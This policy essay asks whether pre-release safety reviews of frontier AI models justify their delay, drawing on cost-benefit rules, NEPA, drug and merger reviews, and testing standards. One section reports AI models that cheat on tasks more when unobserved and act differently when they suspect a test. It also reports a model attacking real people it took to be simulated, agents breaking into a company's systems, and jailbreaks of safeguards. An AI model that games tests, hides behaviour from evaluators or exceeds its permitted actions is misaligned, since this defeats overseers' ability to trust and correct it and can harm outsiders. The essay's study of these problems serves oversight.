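Making hundreds of harmless start-ups pay for safety tests is hard to justify unless one of the tests might prevent something terrible. Supporters of reviewing AI models before release think one might. Some of the harms they fear, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI, would be vast and irreversible, and developers may not be able to correct the problem after release. Delay is also easier to reverse than release, because a company can't always take back a model it has released. If all of this is true, it can make sense to delay a model that is probably safe.

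### What waiting is worth

The point about keeping options open comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that permanently destroys a natural area.

Suppose a town can flood a valley to make a reservoir worth $10 million. There is a 20 percent chance that the valley contains a rare plant worth $40 million, and a survey would show whether it does within a year. If the town builds now, it can expect $10 million minus 20 percent of $40 million, or $2 million, which is better than never building. If it waits for the survey, the delay cuts the reservoir's value to $9 million, but the town will build only if there is no plant. It can then expect 80 percent of $9 million, or $7.2 million.

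The extra $5.2 million comes from being able to change the plan. Economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision "quasi-option value", and the OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as its conditions. Without the survey, a town that waits a year and then builds can expect only $1 million, so waiting makes it worse off.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he also proposes extra precautions against worst cases, for three reasons. The first is that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, even when it is unlikely. The second is that politicians put off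 precautions that cost money now and help only in the distant future. The third is that a risk whose odds we know differs from an uncertainty whose odds we don't.

Whether the claim about correction holds for AI depends on the model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, but nobody can recall published weights or undo a pandemic.

The claim about learning is weaker. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone built anything. But people learn a great deal about AI by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which delays the benefits, from learning by doing, which risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more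 powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught us a lot.

Their own proposal is a speed limit, a cap on how far a company can scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also conclude that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations was a small example of this approach, because it let people learn from real use while the company could still withdraw the model.

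### A break-even rule

A simple rule shows how much safety a review has to deliver. The review is worth its delay when

*reduction in the probability of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > years of delay × yearly benefit forgone*

If AI brings benefits worth $1 trillion a year, a 60-day delay costs about $164 billion. To justify that delay when a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, a review has to cut the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.16 percentage points, or one chance in 600. Under the same assumptions, a delay of 4.2 years, the average for an environmental review in 2022, costs $4.2 trillion and needs a cut of more than 4.2 points.

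The answer changes a lot with the inputs:

| Yearly benefit forgone | Loss from a catastrophe | Break-even for 60 days | Break-even for 4.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 trillion | 0.16 points | 4.2 points |
| $5 trillion | $100 trillion | 0.82 points | 21 points |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 1.6 points | 42 points |
| $50 billion | $100 trillion | 0.008 points | 0.21 points |
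| $1 trillion | $3,400 trillion | 0.005 points | 0.12 points |

The $50 billion row may be closest to the review of a single model, since users who wait lose only the new model's improvements.

The last row values the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, roughly the figure US policymakers use, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones notes that during the Covid pandemic the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. But this is an argument for spending money, which a government can do by funding safety research without delaying anyone.

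The rule gives a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same weight as a dollar of delayed income, although most people would pay extra to avoid ruin. It leaves out who gains and who loses, even though the developer collects much of the benefit and everyone else shares the danger. It also counts the losses from delay but not the permanent loss of a safe model's benefits if the agency wrongly refuses it.

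Delay can also leave people exposed to other risks for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could protect people from dangers such as engineered diseases. If a ten-year delay cut the risk from AI by four percentage points but added three points of risk from other dangers, total risk would fall by one point.

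### Waiting is not the same as safety research

A review could take 60 days without reducing the risk at all. NEPA's history supports this objection more than any other, because agencies added hundreds of pages to their reviews mainly to survive lawsuits.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows why delay alone can increase the risk of catastrophe. In its model, a powerful AI adds risk every month it is in use, and each advance to a stronger AI adds further risk. If a company makes the same advances more slowly, each one is as dangerous as before, but the AI is in use for more months. Extra time helps only if safety researchers use it to learn something, and nobody has measured how productive their research is.

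Gan works through a scenario with figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the leading company would take 18 months to get from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. It can finish up to 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

By the end, the AI would be about 57 times more dangerous than a proposed limit of roughly 1 percent a month allows. Safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they had all the company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months available. But if their research were only 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, it would take all 30 months and leave no time to build anything.

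Gan proposes doing safety research first. He assumes that the company's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research is considerably less productive than he assumes. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service, including all the value from the first two years.

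The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so these results are weak evidence about the actual danger. They do show that the benefit of a delay depends heavily on what people do during it. A rule that makes a company's safety researchers write documents instead of doing research could use up the year without making the AI any safer.

### Delay has victims too

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made many of these fears well known, now argues against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky heart surgery, where the patient might die on the table but refusing the operation is also dangerous.

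His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33 percent if AI added only 20 years.

The break-even rule also works with lives instead of dollars. Assume, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. A 60-day delay would then lead to about 10 million deaths, so it would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.12 percentage points to break even. A 4.2-year delay would lead to about 260 million deaths and would need a cut of 3.2 points. These thresholds are close to the ones in dollars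 because the losses from delay and from catastrophe are both much larger here.

Bostrom's more detailed models allow for safety progress. Suppose that launching today carries a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, that a year's work would reduce this to 40 percent, and that people have a 2.5 percent chance of dying during the year. Waiting is then better, because someone alive today has a 58.5 percent chance of surviving both the year and a later launch, compared with 50 percent for an immediate launch. But if the risk is down to 5 percent and another year would reduce it to 4, launching now is better, with a 95 percent chance of survival compared with 93.6 percent for waiting.

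In most of these models the best delay is no more than a few years. A delay of many years makes sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow. If safety work achieves almost nothing, an early launch is usually best in Bostrom's models, because waiting gains so little.

Even so, Bostrom favours a pause in many scenarios. He expects safety research to be most productive once people can study the finished system, so he would reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also thinks the launch date should depend on the results of safety tests. This is an argument for a short review just before release and against a long moratorium now.

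In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the position that Bostrom and Amodei have taken "abhorrent". Critics in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that a sum of life-years leaves out much of what people value. The reply there concedes that counting only people alive today may not be the correct view, but defends it as one part of a larger one. Whether to count future people matters a great deal, because extinction would prevent them all from existing. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

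### Rivals

If one company waits and a less careful one releases an equally dangerous model, the delay achieves little. Suppose a review would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, but there is a 50 percent chance that a rival will cause the same catastrophe anyway. The review then reduces the risk by only about half a point. It could even increase the risk if the delay lets the rival take the lead.

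Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. A 60-day review would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if it stopped all work on new models, but it might use up almost none if the developer kept training the next model during the review. A 4.2-year halt would use up the entire lead, since it would last several times as long.

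So the worry about rivals is a strong argument against long delays but a weak one against short delays. It also gets weaker if both countries adopt similar rules, although Bostrom warns that a pause agreement could lead to cheating or to conflict over alleged cheating.

### Rules can be irreversible too

Dean Ball worries that governments will regulate before they understand what they are regulating. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told the 80,000 Hours podcast, meaning that early rules limit later choices. One of his examples is AI that learns new skills on the job. A developer might do this by giving a model a much longer working memory, which would change little for regulators. But if the model instead kept rewriting its own weights, the results of last month's safety test might no longer apply.

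Ball would act early only against well-defined threats. Quantum computers, for example, will be able to break much of today's encryption, so governments have sensibly set standards for replacing it.

The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, replied that a government that waits until it can see the danger may not have time to respond. Passing rules early also lets officials find out what works and fix the rest. That is a good plan if legislators do revise the rules, but Congress left NEPA's central clause almost unchanged for half a century. Keeping options open can therefore also be a reason to hold back a law that would be hard to repeal.

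Ball's own record suggests a middle course. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because he was unsure what the catastrophic risks were. Soon afterwards OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned through problems before answering, and he concluded that AI was improving faster than he had thought. That was one reason he supported the lighter SB 53 a year later.

### How large is the risk?

Experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Ball considers the odds that an AI will turn against humanity "quite low", though he takes seriously the risk of terrorists using AI. Jones cites surveys of experts in which the average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was above 10 percent.

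In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament whose participants still disagreed widely about the risk from AI after months of debate. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent.

These numbers don't all measure the same thing, since some are about extinction and others include lesser disasters or cover a shorter period. Nor can anyone check them against past cases. But they do show when the disagreement matters. This table uses the first example's benefit of $1 trillion a year and loss of $100 trillion:

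| If the total risk is | A 60-day review must remove | A 4.2-year review must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 43% of it | More than all of it |
| 3% | 5.5% of it | More than all of it |
| 10% | 1.6% of it | 42% of it |
| 75% | 0.2% of it | 5.6% of it |

The table understates the case for delay because a loss of $100 trillion is too low for human extinction. It also overstates that case in one respect, since the total risk comes from many models and reviewing one can remove only part of it. Still, someone who believes the 10 percent figure could easily support a 60-day review and oppose a 4.2-year one. Someone who believes the lowest figure would need very good evidence that even the short review works.

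A higher figure for the loss would make delay look better in every row. Another objection is that if the loss is large enough, almost any probability will justify almost any delay. Suppose someone values humanity's whole future at a billion trillion dollars and claims that a new spreadsheet program has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying it. By the break-even rule, avoiding that risk would be worth $1 trillion.

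Sunstein (2003) explains in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* why this can't be a sensible way to decide. He calls the strongest form of the principle "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Someone else could claim that the spreadsheet has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity.

The break-even rule depends on how much of the risk a particular review removes, which could be tiny even if the total risk is large. The usual reply, that the estimates for AI are not tiny, is fair about the total risk. If that risk is 10 percent, people can take it seriously without invoking one-in-a-billion chances. But a supporter of review should also be able to explain how it would catch a dangerous model, which is difficult because safety tests miss things.

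### Can someone oppose NEPA and still want AI rules?

In *Another Step Forward in NEPA Reform* (2025), James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute quotes his book's call to replace the precautionary principle with a "Proactionary Principle", and he uses NEPA as his first example of what to change.

Other critics of NEPA want strict rules for frontier models. One is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI and founded Balsa, a policy group that works on permitting. He has argued for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he supported SB 1047. Yet in *NEPA, Permitting and Energy Roundup #2*, he calls for Congress to repeal NEPA outright.

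He complains that NEPA makes officials ask whether an agency followed the procedure and never whether a project is worth doing. He discusses a nearly finished 102-mile power line that would have connected 160 renewable energy projects to the grid. An environmental group blocked it over 20 acres of a wildlife refuge, although the developers had offered the refuge 35 acres in return. Balsa had earlier planned to replace NEPA's procedures with a cost-benefit analysis, followed by a vote of the people affected.

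That test can reasonably lead a person to want less review for power lines and more for AI. The worst result of approving the power line was the loss of 20 acres, and delay held back a large amount of clean energy. Approving a frontier model could, at worst, lead to billions of deaths.

Nuclear power is a harder case for Mowshowitz, because people have also feared catastrophe from reactors. He supports deregulating them and thinks nuclear power is far safer than its reputation. But on a proposal to treat small reactors like X-ray machines, he writes that he would first want to see "the safety case", the argument and evidence that the reactors are safe. Decades of operating records could support such a case for reactors, while frontier AI has no comparable record. That difference is real, but reactors had no long record in the 1960s either, and a sceptic could say that people who fear AI are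 repeating the mistake of those who feared nuclear power.

Mowshowitz's position is harder to defend when it comes to how officials behave. Critics of NEPA believe that agencies and courts turned a modest duty into years of paperwork. Anyone who thinks government usually works this way should expect an AI agency to do the same, and a greater danger would probably make its officials ask for even more documents. Mowshowitz can answer that the rules he supports cover only a few companies and don't let every opponent sue. But he couldn't consistently defend an open-ended duty to study AI risks just because the risks are large, since a study that changes nothing about the model is no more useful when the danger is extinction.

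## Can clear standards and deadlines keep safety reviews short and useful?

A duty to study AI risks is easier to defend if the law also sets the result a model must reach and a deadline for finishing the review. NEPA long lacked both a required result and a deadline.

### One rule written two ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop people from using a new model for cyberattacks. It could require an assessment:

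> Before release, the developer must assess the reasonably foreseeable ways people could use the model for cyberattacks and describe appropriate measures to prevent them.

Or it could set a pass mark:

> The developer may not release the model if ten accredited testers, working 40 hours each, find a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks.

(A universal jailbreak is a general method of getting around a model's safety rules, as opposed to a trick that works on one request.)

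Under the first version of the rule, a critic can complain that the assessment ignored attacks on water companies. If the developer adds a chapter on them, another critic can ask about hospitals. Both complaints are reasonable, and the rule gives the developer, the regulator or a judge no way to decide when the assessment is complete.

Under the second version, the testers finish in a week, and the result is whether they found a jailbreak. People can still dispute the testers' competence, but one accreditation rule can settle most of that in advance for all models.

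People then argue over where to set the pass mark. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tried. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The newer models would have passed a one-hour mark that the older ones would have failed, but probably none would have passed a mark of 400 hours.

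Choosing the number can also be slow. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office reported that the US workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a standard. A company that releases a model every three months would release about 28 in that time. Legislators could write the first number into the law, but they would then have to keep it up to date.

A standard also does little good if officials can waive it. In January 1969, an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out and spilled over three million gallons, a disaster that helped get NEPA passed. Xuereb (2026) recounts in *The Price of Speed* that federal rules required 300 feet of protective steel casing, but the government had let the company use 239.

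A pass mark covers only the risks being tested. The jailbreak rule, for example, would do nothing about a model that starts an attack without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### What the tests measure

Hacking is probably the easiest danger to test. A tester sets up a computer network with known weaknesses, hides a file in it and tells the model to fetch the file. The model either gets the file or doesn't, so a regulator could easily write a limit based on the result. Deciding where to set that limit is much harder, because the same skill helps a hospital find weaknesses in its own network. The practice network may also lack the human defenders that a real attacker would face.

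Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified hacking test, so a developer can't prove that its model falls below the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, check the assessments. These checks would add some time to each review.

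A government could publish the test's method and pass mark but keep the individual tasks secret, since a developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them. Driving examiners similarly publish the rules of their test but not the route.

Biological danger is harder to test because nobody can ethically check whether a model helps people release a pathogen. Testers use substitutes, such as exam questions or harmless laboratory work. In 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners gave expert virologists difficult practical questions in their own specialities. The experts got about 22 percent right, and OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 percent. So the model knew a great deal, but the score doesn't measure how many more people could make a virus with its help. A rule that no model may outscore the experts would have banned o3, and presumably every better model since. To avoid that, a regulator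 would have to test the safeguards instead, again by measuring how many hours it takes to jailbreak the model.

Loss of control is the hardest risk to test for, because testers must estimate what a model will do, not only what it can do. If they run 1,000 scenarios and the model never misbehaves, then by a standard statistical rule they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of misbehavior is below about 3 in 1,000. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, there could still be up to 30,000 bad outcomes daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million scenarios without a failure, and the scenarios would have to resemble real use.

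The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* concludes that "there is no settled science of frontier assessment". It notes that models outgrow the tests, that test results have no stated margin of error, and that a certificate issued on one date is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls only while the test ran. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The standard was clear and measurable, but for years it did little to limit what these cars emitted in normal driving.

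AI models can also tell when someone is testing them, without being programmed to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from safety tests and other benchmarks and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models, all older than Anthropic's current ones, scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

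Being able to recognise a test doesn't mean that a model behaves differently in one. The evidence on that from late 2026 is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated 34 percent of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated 7 percent of the time. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. The results come from a few days' work on one task, as peralice acknowledges.

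*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, reports a similar result for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the others. But the two groups may have contained different kinds of episode, and suspecting a test didn't always lead to safe behavior. In one case, a model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse to pour a liquid, then decided that pouring it was probably the expected answer, and poured it.

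*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how AI agents respond to a warning or restriction during a long task. All six models studied did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct explanation of the test's purpose moved its results substantially one way and a false explanation moved them the other. A safe model could therefore fail because it misunderstood what the test was for. The researchers work for OpenAI, which benefits from this conclusion, though they also had access to real-use data that outsiders rarely see.

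A regulator therefore can't subtract a few points from every score, because the scores may be too low as well as too high. Developers' own reports don't settle which. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to examine its safety audits of Mythos 5.2. It judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company reported very little about whether those choices became better or worse.

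*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Under an approval law with a deadline, someone would have to decide whether such a refusal counts as a pass.

During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks that nothing is real. A regulator could follow this advice by letting a failed test block a model, without treating a passed test as proof of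 safety.

Researchers at West Virginia University measured car exhaust on the road and helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The AI equivalent is to monitor models in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and says each has its limits. But monitoring real customers' use only works after release, so it can't be the standard a model must meet before release.

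A legislature could currently write a workable pass mark for safeguards and perhaps for hacking, but not for loss of control. Setting one for loss of control anyway might be worse than requiring an honest assessment, because officials would stop looking for problems once the model passed.

### What deadlines did to environmental reviews

In June 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment. It also limited most statements to 150 pages and assessments to 75. An agency can extend the deadlines after consulting the applicant. The page limits don't count citations or appendices, so a statement can still run to 1,700 pages if most of them are appendices.

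Nobody can yet say how well the time limits work. Reviews were already getting faster before 2023, and the figures for 2024 can't show the effect of a two-year limit, because any statement started and finished between June 2023 and December 2024 took less than two years, and the slower ones were still unfinished. An agency can also do more of its work before the clock starts, and Liscow warns that time limits may push delay into other parts of the process.

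Much tighter deadlines are possible. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures for certain energy and mining projects that allowed 14 days for an environmental assessment and about 28 for a full environmental impact statement. The next month it finished its assessment of a uranium mine in Utah in 11 days. That speed proves that an agency can write a document quickly when its leaders insist, but it is little evidence that the document was good. Xuereb argues that this sort of reform redistributes the costs of development rather than reducing them, leaving the public with the risk while companies get the growth.

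Congress added a paid fast track in July 2025. A sponsor that pays 125 percent of the study's expected cost gets an assessment within 180 days or a full statement within a year. It's too early for useful results, since a one-year review that began in late 2025 would only be ending now. The fee doesn't protect a project from lawsuits, so a sponsor could get its statement in 12 months and then spend another 18 winning in court.

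A deadline for judges would help shorten court challenges. In 2023, California passed a law that gives courts 270 days to resolve challenges to certain projects under the state's version of NEPA. The first project the governor certified under the law, a reservoir, got a court ruling about seven months later. That is only one case, but it was much faster than the federal median.

### Drug reviews

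The FDA has the longest record with review deadlines. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, and in return the FDA agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide on applications. The Government Accountability Office found that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined the side effects of those targets. It found that approvals bunched up in the last two months before the deadline, and that drugs approved in those months were more likely than similar drugs approved at other times to be withdrawn for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning. In the original paper, the odds of a safety withdrawal were about 5.5 times as high, but few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3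 to 28.

FDA staff disputed the data. Carpenter's team corrected some of it but stood by the main finding. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

The deadline may not have caused all of this. Drugs that raise awkward questions take longer to review, so their decisions would tend to fall near the deadline anyway. But a deadline could make things worse. A reviewer who is uneasy about a liver result in the ninth month can either ask for another analysis and miss the deadline, or decide with the evidence available.

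The benefits of faster reviews may well have outweighed the harms. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. This is only partly reassuring for an AI law, because the harm from one bad drug is limited and the FDA can take it off the market. If the worst outcome from AI is a catastrophe, a few bad last-minute decisions could outweigh all the time saved.

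### Merger reviews

Companies that plan a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and then usually wait 30 days. If the government does nothing, they can go ahead. If it wants a closer look, it demands more documents, and the companies must wait another 30 days after providing them. To stop the deal, the government normally has to go to court.

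In recent years the agencies have asked for more documents in only about 2 percent of cases, so the great majority of companies get a quick answer. The rest can wait around a year, because the agencies can demand documents without a fixed limit and companies often agree to give the government more time.

Even the short wait seems to discourage some bad deals. In 2000, Congress raised the deal size at which companies must notify the government. The economist Thomas Wollmann found that mergers between competitors then rose sharply among the deals that companies no longer had to report.

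A similar rule for AI would give an agency 30 days to pick out the few models that need further review. This is attractive if most new models are minor updates, but less so for the models that people worry about, because the agency might want to keep reviewing every one of them after the 30 days.

### When time runs out

A deadline means little until the law says what happens when an agency misses it.

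Automatic approval after a deadline is the most generous option for developers. Until 1962, US law allowed a new drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey's requests for more data on thalidomide kept the drug off the market only because each one restarted the clock. The outcome depended on one stubborn reviewer, and the drug might have been approved by default if she had been absent for two months.

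If a missed deadline means automatic refusal, or if nothing can proceed without a decision, the applicant bears the delay. From 1976, a company in the United States could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency hadn't acted within 90 days, or by an extended deadline. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a finding on each chemical first. Between 2017 and 2022, the agency met the 90-day deadline less than 10 percent of the time, according to the Government Accountability Office. It was also short of staff, so the new rule may not be the only cause.

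NEPA now lets the applicant sue for a new deadline. This avoids approving or refusing anything by accident, but a company may not want to take its regulator to court. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company's profits depend on continued FDA approvals, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency. An AI developer releasing a new model every three months would be in the same position.

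Liscow mentions two gentler options. Pennsylvania refunds the application fee when a state agency is late. Germany can let a company start building before it has the final permit if approval looks likely and the company agrees to pay for any damage and to restore the site if the permit is denied. Tesla began its factory near Berlin on those terms. An AI developer could get something similar, such as permission to offer a model whose review is overdue to a limited group of customers from its own servers. This wouldn't work for published weights, because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

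For a model that could cause a catastrophe, automatic approval seems the worst choice, because an overworked agency would let through the models it hadn't had time to check. A limited release with a right to a quick court ruling looks better, though nobody has tried it.

### Staff and fees

Automatically approving or refusing models when a review deadline passes doesn't fix a staff shortage. Suppose 12 models a year need review and an agency has enough staff to review eight. With automatic approval, four models a year are released without review. With automatic refusal, the backlog grows by four a year, and after two years a newly submitted model waits a year for review.

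Drug reviews support the case for hiring. The FDA used its fees to hire many more reviewers, so the targets don't fully explain the faster decisions. In 2003, Carpenter and other colleagues concluded that the number of staff mattered and that it made little difference whether companies or taxpayers paid for them.

A drug company now pays the FDA over $4 million to submit a full application. A fee of that size would be less than 1 percent of annual revenue for any AI developer above California's $500 million threshold. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first application, and an AI law could do the same. A common worry is that an agency that depends on fees will start to treat companies as customers. That risk is smaller if companies must pay whether or not they win approval and can't apply to a different agency.

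Hiring qualified testers may be a bigger obstacle than funding. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the people who can test frontier models properly increasingly work for private companies. One response is to let private companies do the testing.

### Competing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has proposed what she calls regulatory markets. Hyperdimensional explains that, in Hadfield's view, elected officials should decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, because that is a democratic question. The government would license private regulators to work out the technical question of how to keep a model within that limit, each in its own way. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The government would check the regulators' results and could take away their licences.

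A private regulator with a quicker or more accurate test would win customers, so testing methods could improve much faster than a federal rule. But regulators would also attract customers by making their tests easier to pass. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to a lot of bad debt. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes this as the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

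An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives better evidence because it also tested a fix. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors reported only 7 percent of factories above the legal limit for particles, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

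The danger is real, but a government can reduce it a lot by taking the choice of auditor away from the company. That also removes much of the competition that Hadfield wants. The remedy also depended on rechecking, which works for smoke because a second team can measure it again with the same instrument. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model might escape human control, neither has an instrument that can settle the question. Private verifiers therefore need a measurable standard at least as much as a public agency does.

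OpenAI has begun to let outside assessors in voluntarily, which leaves it to decide how much access they get. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, the safety lab Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models undermine the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo may publish the limits on its own work, so readers will at least know what it couldn't examine. Another assessor, Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the deal falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

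A compulsory scheme may come next. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In the version that Demis Hassabis proposed that month, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of safety standards, though they could pay for shared testing equipment.

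### Four rules against the six conditions

This table compares the compulsory version of Hassabis's plan with three other rules on the six features that made NEPA slow. "Yes" means the rule shares the feature. Some scores are judgement calls. Colorado has since replaced its act.

| Condition | Colorado's 2024 act (assessment) | California's SB 53 (transparency) | Hassabis's plan (approval) | Executive Order 14409 (voluntary review) |
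|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trigger | Yes | No | No | No |
| Open-ended duty to analyse | Mostly | Partly, since developers write their own plans | Undecided: three dangers, no fixed tests | Unknown, because the framework is unpublished |
| No standard that ends the argument | Yes | Yes | Undecided | Yes, as far as outsiders can tell |
| No binding deadline | Yes, but nobody has to wait | Yes, but nobody has to wait | Partly: up to 30 days, with no stated result if time runs out | Partly: up to 30 days, but no limit on export controls |
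| Many possible challengers | No | No | Undecided | No |
| A court can stop the project | Only if the attorney general asks | Unlikely, since the penalty is a fine | Possibly, if a federal agency makes the decision | Not under the order, though officials can use export controls |
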